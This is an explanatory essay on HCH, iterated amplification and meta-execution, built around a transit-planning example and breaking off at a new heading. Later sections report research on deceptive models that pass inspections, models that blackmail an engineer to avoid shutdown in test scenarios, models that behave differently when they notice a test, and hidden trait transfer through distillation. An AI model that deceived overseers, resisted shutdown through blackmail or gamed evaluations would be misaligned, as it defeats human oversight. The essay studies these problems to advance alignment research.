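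A depth limit removes beliefs that nobody ever had a reason to form, because a copy at the bottom has to write the first version unaided. If a copy happens to write a sentence that makes every reader repeat it, that sentence can still reach the top. A limit also doesn't guarantee that the answers converge as depth increases. The contrary official says yes at depth 0, no at depth 1 and yes at depth 2, and never approaches the even split that solves the unlimited equation. Anyone relying on a depth-six verdict about the transit plans would first want to know whether it changes at depth seven.

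The other safeguard is the people in the tree. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that even an unlimited tree consists entirely of humans, whose conduct we can influence. With the right instructions, they might prevent "memetic selection", in which ideas win because they spread well. The overview acknowledges, however, that the result would depend heavily on who the people are and what policy they follow.

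### Predicting the tree or predicting the person

Since nobody can run the full tree, a practical version has to rely on prediction. A prediction algorithm P's direct predictions of HCH's answers could not be checked, because there would be no actual HCH answers to compare them with. Christiano therefore defines HCH^P as P's prediction of what the person would say after consulting HCH^P. A developer can test this prediction by letting a real person consult P and comparing her answer with it.

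Christiano stresses that HCH^P is totally different from P's prediction of HCH, and expects HCH^P to be less accurate in general. Suppose P assigns equal probability to the official preferring trams and preferring buses. In the real tree, two copies who receive the same question on the same morning will give the same preference. In HCH^P, if P draws each answer separately, two simulated copies will contradict each other half the time, and the copy above them will have to make sense of the contradiction. If P predicted the whole tree at once, it could account for the copies agreeing, even if it couldn't predict which option they prefer.

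Two other variants replace the predictor. In max-HCH^A, a reinforcement learning algorithm A looks for the output that the person will rate most highly, and she can consult max-HCH^A while deciding on her rating. A might find a transit plan that no planner would have thought of, or one that only looks good to her. According to Arbital, a system that maximised the score HCH itself would assign seems much more likely to produce good actions, but conventional methods cannot train it because nobody can supply HCH's scores. In HCH^market, traders bet on what the person will say after she consults the market's estimates.

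Christiano hopes that these systems could be as capable as the predictor, learner or traders inside them while remaining faithful to the person's enlightened judgement, provided the person is prudent and wise. By definition they can't be more capable. His intuition is that max-HCH^A can probably match its learner and that the other two probably fall short. He is also unsure whether they would stay faithful, because capability and faithfulness partly conflict. If the official refuses to read anything that might manipulate her, the system is more likely to serve her interests, but it will help her less.

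### Weak and strong HCH

In the original definition, a copy receives some text, returns a reply and cannot be consulted again. Researchers now call this *weak HCH*. In *strong HCH*, messages can contain pointers to other messages and to copies of the person, so a conversation with a copy can continue after its first reply.

Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. Nobody in weak HCH could receive the list, because it would have to fit into a message that one person can read in the time allowed. With pointers, the top person can pass on "the first half" and "the second half" without opening either. Pointers to people allow follow-up questions. If a copy reports that the city can compensate the households, the official can ask "With what?" of the same copy, who will still know what she has read. The official can also return to an earlier stage of the conversation and try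 a different question, or give another copy a pointer to the one who studied the households.

Real people can't be saved and resumed like this. Ought instead has different workers read the same written record, which loses anything the previous worker had in mind but didn't write down. In theory, strong HCH can also solve a wider class of problems than weak HCH, according to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

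### Three ways to read it

*Epistemology of HCH* points out that people ask quite different questions about HCH without saying which they mean, and it distinguishes three readings. One treats HCH as a model of computation, like the abstract machines of theoretical computer science. Researchers replace the human with a simple algorithm or an oracle with assumed properties, then try to prove which problems the system can solve and what resources that takes. Such a proof doesn't depend on whether the official is kind or sensible, so it can't show that her copies would weigh the households properly.

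Researchers can also treat HCH as an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than coherent extrapolated volition because it describes a structure to approximate, but less concrete than a training method. They then assume that HCH's answers are the ones we want, and ask how closely a real system could approximate them and whether that system would be competitive. Ought's experiments with human workers fit this approach. A small team's failure at a task is evidence about what teams of that size can do, but only weak evidence about what a tree of a million people could do.

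Finally, HCH can be a philosophical abstraction that tries to make vague intuitions about enlightened judgement exact. There are no actual enlightened judgements to compare with HCH's answers, in the way that scientists can compare an explanation of lightning with real lightning. We can instead test whether HCH fits our firmest intuitions, for instance that an enlightened judgement draws on many perspectives and doesn't change without new information.

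This reading can make the second premise look safer than it is. If "enlightened judgement" means whatever HCH outputs, the tree matches it by definition. But the official then needs a reason to defer to a million copies of herself who each had an hour, and she can't rely on her reasons for trusting her own long reflection. The premise is a substantive claim only if long reflection remains a separate standard that the tree might fail to meet.

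*Epistemology of HCH* adapts an argument by Joe Collman from a related proposal to show how the tree might fail an intuitive test even if everyone in it is admirable. Suppose a copy is asked to forecast ridership and realises she could use her answer to pass on something far more valuable, such as a cure for a disease. If she cares enough about the world, she may send the cure and leave out the forecast. The copy above her would be glad to have the cure, but it would not be a considered judgement about ridership.

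## Iterated amplification: training a model to imitate the assisted person

Iterated amplification builds the tree one level at a time, using a model in place of all the levels below. The argument's third premise is that the model would eventually reproduce the whole tree's answers.

### One level at a time

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. At the start, X answers at random. H and several copies of X form a composite system, Amplify^H(X), which answers a question Q in a fixed number of steps. H writes a subquestion Q1 and X returns an answer A1. H reads it and writes Q2, and so on up to Qk, after which H writes the final answer A. The result is a transcript:

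(Q, Q1, A1, Q2, A2, ..., Qk, Ak, A)

The copies of X don't have to work at the same time, so H can wait for one reply before deciding what to ask next. This makes the arrangement more flexible than a human team, which struggles with tasks its members can't do in parallel.

X needs far more answers to learn from than a person could write. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H', to predict what H would write at each point in a transcript. They expect H' to need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how H splits questions and combines replies. Four processes run at once:

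1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. H' learns from the transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. H' takes H's place, and Amplify^H'(X) answers sampled questions in bulk.
4. X learns to go straight from each question Q to the answer A, without the subquestions in between.

H has to keep providing examples throughout training. Early on, X's replies are mostly nonsense, so the transcripts show only how H responds to nonsense. Once the replies become useful, H' needs new examples of how H uses them.

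For the transit plans, H would be the official and H' would be a model of how she breaks up questions and weighs the replies. The finished X would imitate a team led by H', which itself imitates the official, so X would be two approximations away from her.

### Two rounds with a permutation

The simplest of the 2018 tasks shows how this builds up. A permutation σ sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Take this one:

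1 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 7 → 3 → 8 → 5 → 1

Here σ(1) = 4, and σ^k(x) is the number you reach by starting at x and following k arrows. X can see the whole permutation and has to find σ^k(x). H can look up one arrow at a time and always gets the right answer. H also knows two rules:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

In the first round X is useless, but H can follow a few arrows without it. Asked for σ^2(1), H looks up σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 6, and answers 6. After many such questions about many different permutations, X learns to follow two or three arrows in one step.

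In the second round, someone asks for σ^4(1). H asks X for σ^2(1) and gets 6, then asks X for σ^2(6) and gets 7. H correctly answers 7 without looking up any arrows. X now learns to follow four to seven arrows in one step.

Each further round doubles the distance, to 15 arrows, then 31, then 63. After five rounds X can answer every question in the task, although nobody ever gave it the right answer to a long one. (In the actual experiment the rounds blur together, because all four processes run continuously.)

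X imitates a team that contains copies of X, so whenever X improves, the team improves too and X has more to learn. In the experiment, X was always slightly less accurate than the team. The team was slightly less accurate on long journeys than X was on journeys half as long, because the team needed several correct replies to get one answer right. To keep training stable, Christiano and colleagues used an average of X's recent versions in the team instead of the latest one.

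The team doesn't have to be efficient for this to work. X can keep learning from ten copies of itself even if together they do only 10% better than one copy alone, but it stops learning if they do no better.

A full tree for σ^32(1) would end in 32 separate look-ups, but training splits each question only once. The deeper levels are present only through the effect of earlier rounds on X's replies to the subquestions. After training, the developers stop splitting questions. X might use the fact that this permutation is a single loop of eight numbers, so 32 steps lead back to the start. Christiano and colleagues want X to be free to take such shortcuts, because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it whole. But when X recommends one transit plan, the official has no tree of subquestions behind that answer to read.

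### Practising the subquestions

The second round only works if X has already practised the first. If the developers had picked k evenly from 2 to 63, only two of the 62 values would have been small enough for H to handle alone. About 3% of the questions would have been useful at the start, and more than half would have involved 32 or more arrows. Christiano and colleagues instead gave equal weight to five bands: 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. A fifth of the questions then came from the easiest band, and X regularly practised everything the team would later ask it.

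They could do this because they knew in advance what the subquestions would be. Nobody knows this for the transit plans. If a designer trained X only on questions like "Which plan is better?", X would have no training in estimating how often trams break down on steep hills, and the official would get a poor reply when she asked. Her subquestions will also change as the replies improve. If she learns from X that one plan runs through a flood plain, she may start asking about drainage, which no one had thought to include in the training questions.

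The choice of questions also affects how X uses its limited capacity. If X is trained on a thousand questions about timetables for each one about evictions, it will probably become much better at timetables, even if the official thinks evictions matter more.

### Learning without a score

A similar loop produced some of the best game-playing programs. In *expert iteration*, a slow search uses a fast model to look ahead and find better moves than the model would choose alone. The model learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, works much like this. The search corresponds to Amplify^H(X).

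In chess, however, the rules determine who has won, so a search that began to favour bad moves would lose games, and the losses would correct it. Iterated amplification has no such external objective. H implicitly defines a good answer by how they split questions and combine the replies, so X has to learn the goal and how to achieve it at the same time.

For example, suppose H forgot the extra arrow in the rule for odd numbers in the permutation task. H would then answer 6 for σ^3(1) instead of the correct answer, 2. X would learn to output 6 too, in perfect agreement with its training data. Similarly, if the official never thinks to ask about tenants, nothing in X's training will indicate that she should have.

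Another approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, aims to infer what people want from what they do. To use it on tasks beyond human scale, developers would have to predict what people would prefer if they had fewer cognitive limitations, which is close to computing idealised judgement directly. Christiano and colleagues object that this requires an accurate model of human thinking, and that the data can't identify the right model because nobody observes people's true preferences. Iterated amplification avoids the problem by having the person do some of the thinking herself.

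### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, increasing the problem size from 8 to 64 as X improved. They used a short program in place of H.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | Halve the number of steps | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
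| Union find | What label does x's group have? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching this pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

Ordinary training on the correct answers was at most modestly faster, but it needed tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question because each answer took three to ten calls to both X and H'.

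The saving in examples is impressive, but it depends heavily on the tasks, in which H followed a few fixed rules that H' could learn quickly. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need much more data, and say that imitating a real H might require a high-quality language model. They still expect learning to split a task to be easier than learning to do it, because a person with X's help has a simpler job than a person without it.

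The shortest-path task bears on the problem of circular questions in HCH. To find the first step from x to y, H begins by asking X for that same step. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are next to x, H asks X how far each one is from y and keeps the closer. In principle, this chain of questions never ends. It works in training because X always gives its current best guess, and comparing two guesses is better than relying on one. H can also look up whether two points are connected, which gives it facts to check the guesses against. An official who asks X "Is plan A better?" in order to decide whether plan A is better has no comparable way to check the answer.

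The experiments show that the training loop can be stable and efficient when the splitting rules are sound. They don't test human decomposition, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they also don't show whether a model could learn the messy ways people would split up real problems. The test problems also covered the same range of sizes as the training problems, so X had to handle new examples of a familiar task, which is much easier than answering a question unlike any it has seen.

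### Copying the answer or earning approval

In 2018 X learned by copying the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead train X to give answers that the team scores highly. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that training on scores changes the method's aim.

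He calls the copying version *imitative amplification*. With unlimited data, model capacity and training time, it would converge on HCH. The scoring version, *approval-based amplification*, generally converges instead on a tree in which people alternate with models optimised to win approval. The official at the top would then be consulting systems that are very good at producing answers people like her approve of, rather than copies of herself.

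As with max-HCH, the answers might be better or might only look better. They might be better because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had. But a model might also learn to leave the evictions out of its summaries because the official rates shorter, happier summaries more highly. Hubinger points out that bad ideas do limited damage if people soon discover they are bad, but that approval-based training will look better than it is if the discovery takes a long time. It could take ten years to discover that a transit plan was bad.

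He also mentions a compromise. The person could write her own answer before seeing X's, then score X by how close it came, which might make HCH the limit again. But this would lose much of the benefit of scoring, since a brilliant approach she hadn't thought of would score poorly for being different from hers. The argument for imitation is clearer if the goal is to track idealised judgement, because its target is the tree's own answers, though scoring may well produce the more capable system.

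Even a model trained to imitate might give simple, unhelpful answers if it took account of their effects, because a person who receives simple answers is easier to predict. Hubinger prefers a *myopic* model, which chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores what happens afterwards.

### Unfamiliar questions

Hubinger distinguishes failures of *outer alignment*, where the training objective is bad, from failures of *inner alignment*, where the objective is fine but the trained model has learned a different one that happened to fit the training data. If HCH gives excellent answers and X doesn't reproduce them, inner alignment has failed.

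This could happen without bad intent. Suppose that in every city in the training data, the cheaper plan also displaced fewer people. The official's team considered both cost and displacement, but X could match all the team's answers by looking only at cost, so its perfect training record would not reveal the difference. For the eastern line, the cheaper plan evicts forty households, and X recommends it although the team would not have.

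A worse possibility is a deceptive model, which behaves well during training because it is pursuing some other goal. Hubinger discusses two defences. In the first, a person helped by an earlier version of X inspects the new version each time the training target changes. This team is at least as capable as anything X has been copying, but X may become more capable than the team if it finds a more compact way to do the same work. In the second, inspection is part of training, and X is penalised whenever the inspectors think it might do something catastrophic. This could prevent deception from arising, or it could teach a deceptive X to pass inspections.

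More recent work on large language models gives some idea of how far good behaviour extends beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models from the AI company Anthropic in fictional scenarios that offered them an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the replies in the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

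The most effective training data consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice, which was quite different from the test. Three million tokens of this data were as effective as about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on the near-copies improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

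This is a problem for the simplest version of iterated amplification, because X learns from bare pairs of questions and answers, which resemble the demonstrations that helped least. The transcripts contain the official's reasons, or at least the subquestions she thought worth asking, but X never sees them in training. Developers could fairly easily train X to give an account of what the team considered along with its verdict. If X had to state how many households each plan would evict, it would be harder for it to judge the plans on cost alone.

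It is uncertain how much this would help. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models would do things that are plainly wrong, whereas the official's question is a close trade-off on which decent people disagree. They also say that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. But their results show that training can carry over to very different situations. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also survived later reinforcement learning.

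One of their side findings is more worrying for a method that relies on imitating a particular person. Models trained on the documents gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" They had learned to describe a character's views without fully adopting them. Even if X could describe the official's views perfectly, it might not apply them to questions that didn't mention her.

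Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's work on understanding what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is also concerned that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently. Iterated amplification in its 2018 form has this difficulty by design, because distillation is meant to produce the answer without the intermediate steps. Anyone who wanted to know how X reached its verdict would have to examine X's internal workings, which is the kind of monitoring that Lindsey wants to improve.

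Testing X more widely would help only up to a point. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers can't put a model in every possible situation and must rely on more limited tests. Models can also notice that they are being tested, which doesn't necessarily make them behave better. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still informative, since models with better scores tended to behave better in real use. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

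Distillation may also pass on traits that aren't visible in the answers. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls* describes a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. Researchers told one model to love owls and had it generate number sequences, then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. The effect generally required the two models to share a starting point or have closely matched base models.

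Iterated amplification comes close to meeting that condition, because X learns from answers that copies of X helped produce. The person writes the final answer, which may filter out much of X's influence. But in practice H' writes most of the answers, and a developer today would probably build H' and X from the same language model. A quirk in that model could then persist through many rounds, even if the official read every answer and found nothing wrong.

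A developer can also use the test for HCH^P here, by comparing X's answer to an unfamiliar question with the real official's answer after she consults X. In the case of the eastern line, she might ask X whether either plan would force anyone to move. If X correctly answers that one would evict forty households, her verdict would then reveal the mistake in X's own verdict. But if X also gets this subquestion wrong, she and X may agree on the cheaper plan, and the test will miss the mistake.

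## Meta-execution: running an agent's decisions through many small steps

In the 2018 experiments, a short program decided how to split each problem. Nobody has such a program for the transit plans, so a designer has to decide how the official's assistants share the work, what each may read, and how their small contributions are combined into a decision. Meta-execution is Christiano's proposal for this. It starts with an agent A, a fast program that already pursues some set of values competently. Many copies of A then work together as a slower agent, Meta(A), which should be more capable and harder to lead astray while keeping the same values.

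In iterated amplification, A would be the latest trained model, and the next model would learn to imitate Meta(A). If A shares the official's values but can't reason very far, Meta(A) should apply those values with much more reasoning, bringing its decisions closer to what she would conclude after long reflection. The procedure doesn't guarantee that her values survive, because that depends on how the copies of A behave at each small step.

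### The three ingredients

Christiano describes meta-execution as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus a level of indirection.

In *functional programming*, a function takes data and returns new data without changing any existing data. For example, a function that sorts a list returns a new, sorted list and leaves the original unchanged. In the annotated version, agents replace the functions, and ordinary language describes the data. A message might read "the list with first element *x* and remaining elements *L*", where *x* and *L* are pointers to further messages. An agent can tell from the words what kind of thing is behind each pointer without opening it.

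Strong HCH contributes pointers to agents, which let a worker resume an earlier conversation.

Donovan, a reader of Christiano's proposal, guessed that indirection changes the question at the top of the tree. Without it, the tree would start from the specific question someone wants answered, such as "Which plan is better?" With it, the tree would start from the generic question "What should the agent do next?", and the question about the plans would become part of the data. In Ought's account, an ordinary mechanism has a person H make many small decisions, such as which subquestion to ask. If this mechanism is M(H), meta-execution is M(M(H)), because a tree of people now makes each of those small decisions. H still does all the work at the bottom of the tree, but now chooses how to make each decision.

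Christiano's code has the same structure. HCH(A, n) answers questions using copies of A and at most n operations. Meta(HCH(A, n)) turns this question-answerer into an agent by asking it what an agent should do. The new agent has the same kinds of inputs and outputs as A, so it can replace A in another round.

Donovan also asked whether the first two ingredients mainly make the system more capable and indirection mainly makes it more robust. This seems roughly right, although pointers also add robustness because they let the system handle a long text that no single agent reads.

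### Messages, agents and operations

A message consists of text and pointers, and each pointer leads to another message or to an agent. A worker (an agent dealing with a message) can at first see only that message. There are four things it can do:

- look at what is behind a pointer, which may reveal more pointers
- spawn a new agent and receive a pointer to it
- send an agent a message, which can include pointers the sender has never opened, and see the reply
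- reply to whoever asked, which ends the worker's task.

Messages and agents never change. If a worker asks a copy whether a plan runs through a flood plain, there are then two copies, one that remembers the question and one that doesn't, and a worker can return to the second for a fresh opinion. This is easy with a program because a computer can save it at any moment, which is one reason Christiano assumes that the agent A is digital.

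Budgets pass from parent to child and back as in Ought's scheme. Christiano suggests giving the first agent something like a billion operations. Each look and each message sent use one operation. A worker with no operations left has to reply at once, but it can explain that it ran out and ask for more.

### Finding the lowest of three bids

Suppose three firms have offered to build a bus shelter for 7, 3 and 5 thousand, and the official wants to know the lowest bid. The tree below shows the starting messages. Italics mark pointers, and each message is indented under the one that points to it.

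- "What should an agent in state *state* do after receiving input *input*?"
  - *state*: "There is nothing to remember."
  - *input*: "What is the lowest bid in *L1*?"
    - *L1*: "The list with first element *x* and remaining elements *L2*"
      - *x*: "7"
      - *L2*: "The list with first element *y* and remaining elements *L3*"
        - *y*: "3"
        - *L3*: "The list with first element *z* and remaining elements *L4*"
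          - *z*: "5"
          - *L4*: "The empty list"

Worker 1 sees only the top line and has a budget of 20 operations. A worker who asks about the rest of a list reserves three operations, one to request a comparison and two for the comparing worker to open both bids.

| Step | Worker | Operation | Worker's budget | Budget in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Looks at *input* | 19 | 19 |
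| 2 | 1 | Spawns Worker 2, asks for the lowest bid in *L1*, hands over 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | Looks at *L1*, sees *x* and *L2* | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | 2 | Spawns Worker 3, asks for the lowest bid in *L2*, hands over 11 | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | Looks at *L2*, sees *y* and *L3* | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | Spawns Worker 4, asks for the lowest bid in *L3*, hands over 6 | 3 | 14 |
| 7 | 4 | Looks at *L3*, sees *z* and *L4* | 5 | 13 |
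| 8 | 4 | Spawns Worker 5, asks for the lowest bid in *L4*, hands over 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 9 | 5 | Looks at *L4*, replies "There is none" | 0 | 11 |
| 10 | 4 | Replies "*z*", returns 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 11 | 3 | Spawns Worker 6, asks "Which is lower, *y* or *z*?", hands over 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 12 | 6 | Looks at *y* (3) and *z* (5), replies "*y*" | 0 | 8 |
| 13 | 3 | Replies "*y*", returns 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 14 | 2 | Spawns Worker 7, asks "Which is lower, *x* or *y*?", hands over 2 | 3 | 7 |
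| 15 | 7 | Looks at *x* (7) and *y* (3), replies "*y*" | 0 | 5 |
| 16 | 2 | Replies "*y*", returns 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 17 | 1 | Replies "Output *y* and end in state *state*" | 5 | 5 |

No worker sees all three bids, and Worker 1 gives the final answer without learning what the lowest bid is. Workers 2, 3 and 4 make the same first two moves because they are copies of A in situations that look identical to them. Worker 4 asks about *L4* because it can't tell that *L4* is empty. Ought points out that a computer could save such decisions and reuse them. A worker that chose a move without opening a pointer would have chosen the same move whatever the pointer led to.

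How the budget is divided matters as well as its total. If Worker 1 had kept one more operation for itself, Worker 5 would have received a question but been unable to open *L4*. It would have returned an error message, and Worker 4 would have had to ask again using the operations it had kept.

The final reply is still a message with pointers in it, and the agent has to output actual characters. A conventional program extracts them by asking smaller and smaller questions. It first asks what string the agent should output, then what the first character is, and what is left when that character is removed. Each character has a code number, which for "3" is 51. The program can ask whether the number is zero and whether it is even, then ask for half of it, ignoring any remainder, and repeat:

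51 → 25 → 12 → 6 → 3 → 1 → 0

The answers are odd, odd, even, even, odd, odd, and then zero. The odd and even answers give the binary digits of 51, lowest digit first (1 + 2 + 16 + 32 = 51). This takes thirteen yes-or-no questions, and the program repeats a question if the reply is neither "yes" nor "no". The five remaining operations are not enough for this, so the program needs an additional budget. It asks what state the agent should end up in only after it has determined the output. The state is a message, so the program doesn't need to parse it.

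This is far more work than a bus shelter warrants, and further rounds multiply it. If choosing each of the fifteen operations in the trace took its own tree of fifteen operations, the total would be 225, and a third layer would bring it to 3,375. Distillation is supposed to keep the amount of computation manageable by training a fast model to replace each layer.

### What this adds to a tree of questions

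Pointers let workers use material that is too long for any of them to read. In one of Ought's examples, a worker who has to summarise a book reads the first few sentences and holds a pointer to the rest. Recursive language models, which inspect a long text piece by piece, now use a similar idea. The official's team could handle a million pages of tenants' letters this way. But a letter can affect the result only if a worker opens it, and workers have to use brief descriptions to decide which letters to open.

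Pointers to agents also reduce the loss of detail between levels. One of Christiano's sample messages is a request for the smallest element of a list *according to* a particular agent. The official could similarly ask for a ranking of three routes by harm, according to a copy that has read the evicted families' letters. That copy would not have to summarise what it learned for someone else to apply.

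One reader of Christiano's work noticed that if a worker can keep returning to the same copy, it might let that copy do all the thinking, and then the system hardly divides the problem. The budget limits the total thinking but doesn't force the workers to share it out. A long-running copy would have the advantages and dangers of one person's long reflection, and a rule against long conversations would remove both.

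Third, indirection lets workers examine how the agent makes its decisions. When the official decides to ask about cost before evictions, her reasons are in her head. With indirection, a tree of messages produces that decision, and another worker can read the messages. Workers can also plan a step before anyone takes it. Ought suggests a further command that turns the whole computation into data, so that new agents can investigate it afterwards. One of them could find out whether anybody opened the eviction file before Worker 1 recommended the cheaper plan. A worker estimating costs could check how its parent will use the figure and choose suitable units without asking.

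Ought suspects that this may be circular. A system that could understand its own enormous computations could repair many of their failures, but it would have to reach that understanding through workers who each see only a small part. The workers also can't examine what happens inside the smallest steps. A worker can discover that Worker 7 preferred 3 to 7, but not why. This hardly matters when the step compares two numbers, but it matters more when the step is a feeling that forty lost homes are worse than a slow bus.

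### Why nothing is ever overwritten

Christiano accepts that many other designs could in principle carry out the same computations, including ones in which workers write to a shared memory. He prefers immutable data because workers who could change shared data would need to know which changes were safe. Suppose a worker finds an outdated ridership forecast in a shared file. Correcting it might help everyone, or it might ruin the work of a colleague who is deliberately using the old forecast as a baseline. Ordinary programs avoid such accidents through conventions about which parts may change which data, and these conventions differ from program to program. Copies of A would need, from the start, a convention that covered every task they might face.

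If nobody can change anything, a worker only has to judge what reply would be accurate and helpful to whoever asked. Ought similarly argues that when a change can affect distant parts of the tree without passing through the worker's parent, it is unclear what the worker should be trying to do.

This is a good argument, but it relies heavily on the word "helpful". A worker who receives the question "How bad is this?" with a pointer to one family's situation may not know whether the parent wants a number to add to other numbers or a reason to reject the plan outright. But the parent can explain which it wants in the message. If the reply is still the wrong kind of answer, the parent can ask again, and nobody else's work will have been damaged.

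### Writing a report together

The copies can revise a shared draft without changing any existing message, even in tasks that seem to call for a draft everyone can edit. Suppose the official's copies are writing a 200-page report on the eastern line, with twenty chapters of ten pages each. A top message points to the chapter messages, and each chapter message points to its pages, which makes 221 messages in all. A copy who corrects a page returns a new page, a new chapter message that points to it, and a new top message. Both drafts share the other 218 messages, so the correction takes very little work.

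When two copies work at once, each returns a draft without the other's changes, and their parent has to ask someone to merge them, supplying pointers to both versions and the original. Merging is simple if the copies corrected separate typing errors. But suppose one finds that two of the forty homes are empty and changes the figure to thirty-eight in chapter 2, while the other works out compensation for forty households in chapter 9. A straightforward merge would find no conflict, because the edits are on different pages, and the report would contradict itself.

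Ought describes a more flexible arrangement that might catch this. Every worker's notes and answer stay open after the first reply, and later workers keep making small improvements. When an answer changes, the system marks work that depends on it as stale, so that someone will revise it. This would flag chapter 9 if its author had got the figure by asking a recorded question, but not if she had typed it from memory. It would also help with a more general weakness of one-way trees, in which replies are final and one careless worker near the top can spoil the whole result.

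One drawback of this arrangement is that an algorithm has to choose what to revise next, because no worker sees the whole tree. Ought has only a best guess about how budgets would work. Another drawback is that if workers overwrite their notes, a later editor sees the latest version without the reasoning that led to it. Immutability is still possible, because a series of fixed drafts can replace an editable one. But in Christiano's version the parent has to track which parts depend on which, and in a long report that may be most of the work.

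Talking to a real tenant is harder than revising a document, because nobody can return her to the state she was in before the first question. Ought proposes a pointer that workers can't copy and can use only once. Each of her replies would come with a new pointer for the next message, so two workers could never negotiate with her at the same time. Alternatively, the system could store the transcript behind an ordinary pointer and rerun the whole tree after each reply. That would keep everything inside the tree immutable, but it would take a lot of computation unless the system could reuse most of its earlier work.

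### How much each worker should see

The rules so far don't limit how much a worker may read at once, and two versions of the scheme differ sharply on this. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much as she can manage. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, a worker can read only messages from a limited set, and everything else must stay behind pointers. Christiano wants low-bandwidth workers mainly as protection against harmful inputs, although he later concluded that meta-execution can't provide this protection on its own.

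In *Universality and security amplification*, he feels fairly safe with workers who might face any of 10⁸ queries and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and is unsure where between them the trouble would begin. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ queries allow messages of two words and 10³⁰ allow about seven. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so the same limits allow very roughly 10 to 38 words of it. A narrow worker might therefore be unable to read a single paragraph of a tenant's letter.

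There are so few possible messages that a table of prepared answers could replace the worker. If each answer took thirty seconds, filling in 10⁸ entries would take about 400 years of full-time work, so 400 people could do it in about a year. Any doubt that lookups in such a table, however many, could settle the choice between transit plans applies equally to narrow meta-execution.

A reader asked Christiano how the scheme would find the meaning of a twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. He answered that a worker could try each way of cutting the sentence in two, ask what each half might mean, and then ask how plausible the combinations are. There are nineteen places to cut, and each half needs the same treatment, so Christiano acknowledged that working through every split would be exponentially slow. One natural reading is that the undisciplined children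 *tended* to be unable to sit still. A person who reads the whole sentence may see this at once, but Christiano thought the scheme would need a much deeper search to find it.

He is more hopeful about images. He tried a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows. One player might say it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend the ears by describing two lines that meet at an angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to see. After three rounds he believed that an honest player could win quite easily, and that amplification could classify images by following the same steps in reverse. But three rounds are not much evidence, and the players could see the whole picture, which must have made it much easier to find the right claims to defend.

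Narrow workers lose some skills that depend on seeing everything together, such as fluent translation. Christiano accepts that after enough rounds the agent might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hopes it could compensate by learning to use outside sources, including human experts, with suitable caution. He leaves open the separate question of whether enough narrow workers could still reason their way to almost anything.

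The choice also affects whose judgement the tree reflects. A wide worker can read a family's whole account of losing their home and respond as the official would. A narrow worker responds only to fragments, so somebody has to specify how to combine these responses into a verdict. The verdict may then depend more on that person's theory of judgement than on the official's character. Christiano estimates that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance it will rely on an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance it will rely on a messy one learned from humans. An explicit core would be easier to check, but the official would have less reason to regard its conclusions as hers.

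Wide workers keep more of her judgement, but nobody could test them on every message they might receive, and a clever enough argument might mislead every copy who read it. The two versions can still share the early research. If wide workers can't divide a task successfully, narrow ones can't either. If wide workers succeed, researchers can try to divide each of their steps into smaller ones for narrow workers.

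## What many limited workers can compute and what they can know

When a problem has a known step-by-step method, enough workers in meta-execution seem largely able to compute what one mind with a large memory could, even if each worker can read very little. What the workers can know is less certain, because a team can run a program without error and still not find out what the program has learned.

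### One cell at a time

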